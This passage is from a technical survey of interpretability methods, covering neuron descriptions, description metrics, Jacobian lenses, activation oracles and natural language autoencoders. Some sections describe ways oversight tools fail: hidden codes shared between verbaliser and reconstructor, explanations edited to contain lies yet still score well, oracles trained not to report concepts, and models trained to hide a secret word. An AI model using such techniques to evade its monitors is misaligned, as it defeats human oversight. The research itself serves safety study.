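The penalty also makes training understate how active the feature is, because lowering its activation from 1 to 0.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Newer versions avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations (TopK) or by setting those below a learned threshold to zero (JumpReLU). The penalty can also favor combined features. Describing a forced door together with a fire exactly adds a penalty of 0.2 with two features, but only 0.1 with one feature for the combination. If such pairs are common enough,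 the autoencoder may learn a feature for "forced door and fire" even though the network handles the two events separately.

The reconstruction is also incomplete. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that putting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. It added that the usual way of reporting results hid this, because a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Studies of circuits can avoid this drop in performance by adding the reconstruction error back, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does. The model then gives exactly its original outputs, but part of the computation passes through the error term, which nobody has described.

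### The case for going back to neurons

In 2024, an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, reported very significant progress on superposition, thanks largely to sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, who helped find the early examples of polysemantic neurons, now argues that the field was solving a problem that mostly didn't exist. He thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars is detecting a V shape they share, as Newsroom America reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post…* (2026). He also withdraws the original example of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Later neurons were supposed to recover the car feature from that combination, but he found none that did.

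Superposition, unlike the other account, predicts that a network short of neurons should use the same neuron for unrelated things. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help its deep layers learn, in versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The small versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. With size and training data unchanged, the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

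For the remaining messy cases he proposes "recursive generalization", in which the patterns a neuron detects branch out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

This is good evidence about InceptionV1 but weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to represent. Small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data can learn superposition when their features are sparse, but it is unclear how common superposition is in large networks. A network might also have both readable neurons and features in superposition. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier architectural change that made more neurons interpretable but may have hidden other features more deeply. Its developers took their results as moderate evidence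 for superposition.

### What the 90% counts

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of the poles mainly do one thing, though many also have smaller, related uses. About 7% combine two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are still unexplained. By contrast, a 2023 project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a study at Anthropic the same year, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

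These figures come from different models and tools and count different units, so they don't show that the share of readable neurons rose fiftyfold. The newer audit counts a neuron as two successes if its positive pole responds to ships and its negative pole responds to tax law, but a rater who looked at the whole neuron might call it polysemantic. The newer category also allows offshoots.

The number of subjects a neuron appears to respond to also depends on the activation threshold. One neuron in Cammarata's audit responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose its activation is 10 for the Titanic, 4 for other voyages and 3 for steam engines. It then has one subject if we count only activations above half the maximum, but three if we count those above a quarter. A percentile threshold also depends on the texts, because the strongest 1% of activations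 may all concern the Titanic in one collection but include other voyages in a collection that seldom mentions the ship. Errors can also come from the tool used to describe the neuron. Cammarata's tool reported seemingly unrelated functions for this neuron that turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only earlier words.

He acknowledges all this and treats the score as a rough guide. From smaller samples that he studied more closely, he estimates that nearer 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. Even 2–4% of poles left unexplained is a lot for an auditor who fears that someone has hidden something. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so that would be 40,000 to 80,000 of them.

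### Strong activations and what they leave out

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata (2026), tested whether weak activations can be safely ignored in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose MLP layers each contain many small networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted these small circuits into groups called modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

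inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Goodfire test also left one always-active expert untouched. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, though 12% would have sufficed if the researchers had ranked all of them together.

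In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that part of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens. Nobody has run this check on the model that Goodfire tested. The study measured sparsity and selectivity, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 90% figure. It is relevant to how useful that figure is, because a model made of readable neurons can still need hundreds of thousands of them to predict one token.

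Other researchers doubt that readable neurons change much. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His estimate and Cammarata's may both be right, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how the neurons work together to produce an answer. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

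testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, returns to why people wanted to look inside networks in the first place: to anticipate problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations. That is a fair challenge to descriptions drawn from a corpus, since a neuron's activations on ordinary text may not reveal what it does on unusual text. The same challenge applies to sparse autoencoders, which also learn from a sample of activations.

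The case for learned features rests on concepts that no single neuron carries. If a network stores the fire as (−0.5, 0.87), someone who reads its two neurons separately has to discover the combination, but a sparse autoencoder can list it as one item. It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises Cammarata as claiming that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. If so, the autoencoder adds computation and reconstruction error for little gain. Still, two quite different methods would have found many of the same units, which is mildly reassuring about both.

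### How a unit gets a description

The simplest method is to collect the inputs that activate a unit most and ask someone what they have in common. This is slow for thousands of units, so researchers have automated it in several ways.

Network Dissection, introduced in 2017, uses images in which people have labelled every region, for example as "sky" or "wheel". For each label it compares the region where the unit is active with the labelled region and computes their intersection over union (IoU). If a unit is active on 300 pixels, the wheels cover 400, and the two regions share 200, then

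IoU = 200 / (300 + 400 − 200) = 0.4

The unit gets the label with the highest score. A unit that responds to a V shape can't get a correct description this way unless somebody has labelled V shapes.

Models that match images with text remove the need for labelled regions. CLIP, for example, turns images and text into vectors so that an image's vector is close to that of a fitting caption. A researcher can use it to score how well each image fits each candidate phrase, then choose the phrase whose scores best follow the unit's activations.

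The 2023 OpenAI project used a language model to write descriptions of units in language models. It tested each description by giving only the description to a second model, which predicted the unit's activation for each token of a text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Tigges and colleagues use agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it.

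### SemanticLens

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to search a whole network by meaning. Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens* describes three steps. The method first collects the image patches that activate each unit most. It then uses a model such as CLIP to turn each unit's patches into one vector. Finally, it uses concept relevance propagation to estimate how much each unit contributed to a particular prediction.

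Because text and units now have vectors in the same space, an auditor can type a phrase and find the units closest to it. In one of the institute's examples, which concerns the classification of skin images, an auditor might check whether a network has learned that a blue-whitish veil is a sign of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or search for "skin color" and "watermark" to look for unfairness and faults in the data. To audit the whole network, the auditor compares its units with the concepts doctors expect, such as the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution). Units that match none of these concepts are worth examining. If the relevance scores show that such a unit contributes to diagnoses, the auditor can trace it to the training images behind it, then remove the unit or clean the data.

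The reliability of such an audit depends on the model that supplies the vectors. If the model can't tell a blue-whitish veil from an ordinary bruise, a search for the veil may return the wrong units or miss the right ones. A single vector also represents a polysemantic unit poorly, since the vector for a unit that responds to both cats and cars may not be close to the vector for either. SemanticLens therefore includes measures of clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy, which can help an auditor identify units with unreliable labels.

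### Scoring a description

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that nearly all existing tests have the same form. Let a be the list of a unit's activations on a set of inputs, and c a list of numbers saying whether the described concept is present in each input. A test is then a choice of metric M and a score

s = s_M(a, c)

The inputs can be whole images, pixels or tokens, and the values of c can come from people, labelled data or another model. For metrics that only count whether a unit is active, let A be the set of inputs that activate it and C the set that contain the concept. Then, with |A| for the number of inputs in A,

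recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|

precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|

IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron for pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit responds to pets, the overly general description "animal" scores as well on recall as "pet" does, and the overly specific "dog" scores as well on precision. The most common check is to show people a unit's strongest examples and ask whether the description fits. This measures only recall, so it doesn't catch descriptions that are too general.

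To find out which metrics make such mistakes, Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two sanity checks. The missing labels test takes a correct description and removes about half of its concept's labels, as if the description had become too specific. The extra labels test adds labels at random places until there are about twice as many, as if the description had become too general. Both tests were run on real units from image and language models and on idealised units. A metric passes if, in every version of the tests, its score falls by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for more than 90% of units.

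Of 18 metrics, five passed: IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall), cosine similarity, AUPRC and Pearson correlation. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Pearson correlation uses the activations themselves, with no threshold:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (n σ_a σ_c)

Here n is the number of inputs, ā and c̄ are the averages of the two lists, and σ_a and σ_c are their standard deviations.

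Most failures involve units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit responds to 10 inputs out of 100,000, and its description covers those 10 plus 10 others. The description's accuracy is still 99.99%, but its IoU is only 0.5. Sparse autoencoders make this problem worse because they are trained to have features that are rarely active.

A good metric can fail if the inputs are poorly chosen. Correlation passes when researchers sample inputs at random, but fails the extra labels test when half the sample comes from the unit's strongest activations, as in the 2023 OpenAI project. In a separate experiment on units with known concepts, such as the output neurons of a classifier, Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether correct descriptions outscored incorrect ones. Ordinary correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 out of 1. Cosine similarity came second at 0.87, but it is sensitive to a unit's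 average activation. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation with half the sample from the strongest activations scored 0.66.

Two tests of the Goodfire descriptions have opposite weaknesses. In the first, a judge model used a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random. Random passages seldom mention any American state, so "American states" might score almost as well as "Colorado" for the Colorado neuron. In the second, agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that mentioned only Denver could pass this test despite being too narrow, because a text about Denver might strongly activate the Colorado neuron.

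The third Goodfire test is harder to pass with a vague description. The researchers removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could repair. The figure measures how well the description lets the rest of the model keep working, but it gives little information about weak activations.

Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing is only a minimum requirement for a metric. If the test images that show wolves are exactly the ones that show snow, "wolf" and "snow" have the same list c and get the same score on every metric.

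### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

A description can also predict activations well and still reveal nothing about what a network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that sparse autoencoders, probes, input attribution and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

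The salmon result came from making many comparisons without correcting for chance, and the same mistake can happen when choosing labels. If each of 1,000 candidate labels has a 1% chance of seeming to fit a unit by accident, about ten will seem to fit. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend choosing labels on one set of inputs and testing them on another, which removes many of these accidental matches.

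Testing doesn't remove all the labels for random networks, because some of them are accurate. A random layer turns different words into different activations, so some direction will respond more to "dog" than to other words. The random weights may preserve structure already in the input, or they may add some. Either way, the label "dog" can correctly describe what activates that direction, even though training didn't produce it and the network doesn't use it for anything sensible.

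Researchers can check whether the scores reflect learned computation by also running the whole procedure on a network with random weights. If that network's features score equally well, the scores are not evidence of learned computation, though some features of the trained network may still reflect it. Méloux and colleagues argue more generally that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives.

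### What activates a unit and what the unit causes

Nearly all these tests check descriptions of what activates a unit. For h2 in the door controller, such a description would be "a valid badge with a wrong PIN", which leaves out that h2 keeps the door shut. To describe what a unit causes, a researcher has to look at its outgoing weights and intervene on it.

A neuron can look polysemantic when described by its inputs but not when described by its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both when the model is asked about a password-cracking program and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron helps the model produce the word "John", since the program is John the Ripper. An automated description of the neuron's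 inputs did not mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron might still contribute one concept in one context and a different one in another, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single effect. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to that fact.

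An MLP neuron adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by an activation that depends on the neuron's inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. Neurons chosen from descriptions of their inputs and effects generally detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons' output vectors worked about as well as vectors from trained methods.

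## Translating internal states into sentences

A description of a single neuron or feature covers only a small part of an activation. Many features are active at once, so anyone who wants to know what the model represents at one point in a text has to read all their labels and guess how they fit together. Other methods translate the whole activation into words. The simplest produce a list of likely words, and the most complex produce several paragraphs.

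### Lenses that read out words

A language model's last step is to rescale the final residual stream and multiply it by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives a score for every token. The logit lens does the same to an activation h from an earlier layer:

scores = W_U norm(h)

The tokens with the highest scores are the reading. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the top 30. The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that every layer stores information in the same directions as the final layer. This is often false in early layers, and the resulting words make no sense.

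The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, corrects for this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start with a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. If the change is small enough, the shift is roughly the change multiplied by a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. This matrix differs from prompt to prompt. The researchers therefore average it over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

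J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation h from layer ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix and continue as with the logit lens:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

Averaging separates this general tendency from the activation's effect in a particular prompt. Suppose a direction in a model stands for a valid badge, and a small step along it always raises the score of the word "badge" by 1. If the question is whether to admit a visitor, the step also raises the score of "yes" by 2. If the question is whether to turn the visitor away, the step lowers it by 2. When both questions are equally common, the average effect is 1 on "badge" and 0 on "yes", so the lens outputs "badge".

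The lens can show words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". There is also evidence that the model uses what the lens finds. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the part of the activations that the lens reads, the model still spoke fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Anthropic invited outside commentaries on the work, including one from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Another, by Neel Nanda, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

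The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model, and in the last few layers it shows little more than the next token. It has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. An effect that occurs in only a few prompts nearly disappears from the average. The output is a list of words without grammar, so it can't distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans".

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a revised version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates* in October. The original gives every position equal weight, although some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. The new version groups each layer's activations into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, whose main effect is to discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also filters out spurious words and uses a different rule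 for passing derivatives back through the layers. The result is still a single matrix per layer, so it can directly replace the original. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens was better than the original at finding the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning.

### Asking questions about an activation

LatentQA, introduced in 2024, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Training requires questions with known answers, so LatentQA bases them on instructions given to the other model. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to make its next response a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The assistant agrees, and the user then asks whether there is an idea it would like to discuss. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer is that it presents paradoxes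 about quantum mechanics. The instruction in the transcript supplies this answer, but the model being trained receives only the activations and the question.

An activation oracle is a broader version of the same idea. It is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study, and its prompt contains a placeholder token for the activation h. If r is the oracle's own residual stream at the placeholder after its second layer, the method replaces r with

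r + ‖r‖ h / ‖h‖

The second term has the direction of h and the length of r, so the activation is neither too weak to have an effect nor strong enough to overwhelm everything else. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training data have three parts: the LatentQA conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the tokens just before or after the activation. The third part needs no labels because the answers are already in the text.

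Oracles let researchers ask about a specific property, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about brand names being easy to remember. When a question offers two options, an oracle may favour the last one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore asks its question with the options in both orders and averages the results.

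An oracle's answers also come as plain text with no sign of certainty, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) observes. The paper cites a test of released oracles on safety tasks in which about half the answers were too generic to check. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle could barely predict whether a model was about to answer A or B, scoring 0.55 where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. When asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem that the model was about to solve, the oracle made up numbers.

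An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts.

An auditor may learn nothing new from an oracle's answer, even if it is correct. The oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, as any reader of the prompt could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this text inversion and says that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. Supervised training also needs questions whose answers researchers already know, so it can't include examples of a belief or aim that nobody has thought of.

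### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in English without needing a question about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a text explanation, and the other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that explanation alone. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, with English sentences in place of a list of active features. If the reconstruction is close, the explanation must contain a good deal of information about the activation. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

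The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. As with an oracle, the prompt contains a placeholder, and the researchers replace its embedding with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbaliser then generates its explanation one token at a time.

The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and the researchers take its internal state at the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this state belongs to a model that has just read a description, not the original text. A learned linear map plus a constant therefore converts it into the state the researchers want.

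Let h be the original activation, scaled to length 1, z the explanation and ĥ(z) the reconstruction. Training minimises the average squared error over many activations and explanations:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

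If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.6 and the autoencoder's error is 0.18, the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.6 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean scores 0.

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when used as the verbaliser, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe the features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce this description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. This usually brings the FVE to around 0.3–0.4.

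The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning, because the verbaliser chooses discrete words and the error can't be propagated back through them. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several explanations, and each receives a reward equal to minus its reconstruction error. Suppose three explanations lead to errors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2, averaging −0.3, so training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving far from the language it learned in the warm start. Meanwhile, the reconstructor takes an ordinary training step on the same explanations.

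The FVE grows roughly logarithmically with the number of training steps. It reached 0.6–0.8 for the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and evaluated. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

### What a good reconstruction leaves open

The loss does not require the explanation to be true. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "fire" and "flood" in every explanation, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing the activations. The reconstructions would be just as good, but readers would think the activations represented a flood when they represented a fire. Denamganaï proves more generally that a consistent relabelling leaves every reconstruction score unchanged if the reconstructor undoes it, so no such score can show what a reader will learn.

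Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether real autoencoders develop such codes by altering explanations and measuring the FVE again. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its points or translating it into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences caused large drops, but those edits also remove information. They concluded that there was little evidence of hidden codes. In some early runs without a warm start, however, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

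These tests detect codes that depend on spelling, word order or odd phrasing well. They could miss the swap of "fire" and "flood", because a French explanation would use "inondation" and the reconstructor might have learned to treat that as a fire too. A more direct test is to give the explanations to a reconstructor that never trained with the verbaliser. Denamganaï did this for two of the autoencoders that Anthropic released. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor helped a reader at least as much as the original one. For Gemma 3 12B, the original did better on some tests, which suggests that it and the verbaliser share a partly private convention.

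In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found much stronger codes in small synthetic experiments where the content of every activation was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. With an independent reconstructor, most of this dependence disappeared, but the dependence on true claims remained. These were toy models trained on sentences from a fixed template, so the result shows that codes can form under this objective but not how often they do in large models.

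A released autoencoder can also score well without codes or accurate details. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from explanations of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, changed each one to a false alternative, and measured how far the reconstruction score fell. It fell noticeably for only about 2% of them (between 1.6% and 4.2%, depending on the threshold). This is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation did contain a given topic, the method recovered that topic only 28% of the time. The score survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend mostly on the overall gist.

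*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) shows even more clearly that a description can be useful for reconstruction without being true. Zhang and Turner trained one autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another with deliberately false warm-start descriptions. After reinforcement learning, the first had an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible given the text.

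Part of the reason may be that Claude still quoted the last word of the text correctly when told to make everything else up. Earlier work found that the last paragraph of an explanation, which deals with that final token, matters most for reconstruction. Zhang and Turner trained another autoencoder on last paragraphs alone and reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have followed regular patterns that the reconstructor could learn to use.

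Training does remove some errors. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because repeating the same sentence for every activation wastes limited space.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the objective can also fail to reward a true and informative explanation. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of them. If the reconstructor then guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the explanation does not reduce the average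 error.

### Tests with known answers

Reconstruction can't show whether explanations are informative, so researchers test them on cases where they know what the activation should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five such tests, and all three of their autoencoders improved on them during training. Some gains were modest. For example, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder rose from 83% to 86% on a test in which a grader classifies the text using only the explanation. The researchers point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore compare autoencoders with each other and don't show that an auditor needs one.

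Lek and colleagues obtained similar results from the released autoencoders and from their own reruns on three open models. They also used a harder test with pairs of near-identical texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge had to say who lent the book in one text, given an explanation of either that text or its near twin. At the warm start, the judge gave the correct answer about two to three times as much probability with the matching explanation as with the twin's. After a few hundred training steps, the ratio was about three to eleven, so training adds details that distinguish a text from a close neighbour.

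Denamganaï found a harder limit by having a judge read an explanation and choose between a true account of a conversation and fluent rivals with one or two wrong claims. The score was 0% if the judge did no better than with a random explanation and 100% if it always ranked the true account first. Judges scored 12% with Qwen's explanations, about 25% with Gemma's, and 92–100% when they read the conversation itself. When the rivals came from different conversations, methods that used Qwen's explanations or activations scored 58–74%. Explanations are therefore much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from than for checking a particular statement about it.

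The most encouraging independent result comes from models trained to keep a secret word from the user, as in the game Taboo. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and gave the difference to an autoencoder. The autoencoder's explanations revealed the secret word for most of the models, and further training on such differences improved its results on models not used in that training.

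Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a different advantage, access to information that a model has but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B for a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written and an essay author's native language. With almost all of the 32 question wordings, Qwen was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was more accurate still from the text alone, so the text did contain the information needed to answer.

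They also found that longer training doesn't improve every score. All their scores rose sharply in the first 100 training steps, but two, for a book's period and for methods of solving maths problems, then declined while reconstruction continued to improve. One possible reason is that the explanation has limited space, so training may replace a useful remark with a quotation from the text if the quotation lowers the error more.

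Mathematics is a hard case because the reasoning happens inside the model. In *Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) had open models answer competition problems immediately, then used a verbaliser to explain the activation just before the answer. When asked how many diagonals an octagon has, Gemma 3 27B answered 20, and the explanation contained both the general formula and the answer. But the verbaliser could have guessed the problem and written the formula even if Gemma hadn't used it. Few explanations described coherent reasoning, and almost none identified the mistake behind a wrong answer.

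Hu and Greenblatt tried to confirm some of the supposed mistakes by intervention. They corrected the explanation, reconstructed activations from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This gave the right answer on one problem. But across 65 problems, the correction fixed 11 answers and a correction from another problem chosen at random fixed 10, so the single success is weak evidence that the model had made the supposed mistake.

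### How often the sentences are false

A confabulation is a fluent but false statement about an activation or its context. In one text that Lek and colleagues used, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen explanation is right that the text gives someone's real name, but it lists three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

To measure how often this happens, researchers have a language model split each explanation into separate claims and compare them with the text. Zhang and Turner report Anthropic's finding that, for Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details. In their own conventionally trained Qwen autoencoder, only 7.6% of all claims were plausible, although it had a higher FVE than Anthropic's (0.70 against 0.61). In the four released autoencoders that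 Lek and colleagues tested, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies use different models and count different things. Lek and colleagues count a claim as a failure if the text doesn't support it, even when the text doesn't contradict it. But an explanation may predict what comes next, and that prediction could correctly describe what the model expects even if nothing in the text so far supports it. Their figures may therefore overstate how many claims are false. Still, all three sets of results are too poor to justify trusting any single detail in an explanation.

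The studies differ on how training affects false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In Zhang and Turner's experiment, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%, and Lek and colleagues found that confabulation increased along with the FVE in all three of their reruns. The later studies used smaller models, which may explain the difference, but none of the results supports the hope that better reconstruction will eliminate false claims.

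The reconstructor helps only a little in identifying false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that, on average, removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones. Removing a false claim that was related to the text also increased the error more than removing an unrelated one. But the results for single claims were noisy, so sorting claims this way would produce many mistakes. The score can also be manipulated. When Dingeto edited explanations so that they contained a lie but still scored well, the edits removed about 87% of the penalty for lying.

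### Why themes and repetition help

A theme affects much of what a model is about to write, so it probably has a large effect on the activation and therefore on the reward. The exact name of a king has a smaller effect. If the activation indicates Korean history but doesn't identify a king, the verbaliser can use its own knowledge to name a plausible one, and the reward will hardly change. In one of Anthropic's examples, the text is about Korean royal records, and the explanation names the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real collection of such records that the text doesn't mention.

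A claim that recurs across explanations is more credible because a verbaliser's guesses vary. Suppose the verbaliser picks at random among 20 plausible kings whenever the activation doesn't identify one. Explanations of three different tokens will then name the same king by chance only once in 400 times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. The 1-in-400 figure assumes independent guesses, though, and a verbaliser biased towards one king could repeat the same mistake every time.

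A reader who accepts only repeated claims will also miss things that appear just once. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests on Taboo models, the secret word appeared far more often in explanations of the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. They found it less often when they averaged activations over longer stretches of text. But signs that a model had made up information appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging over that passage made them easier to find.

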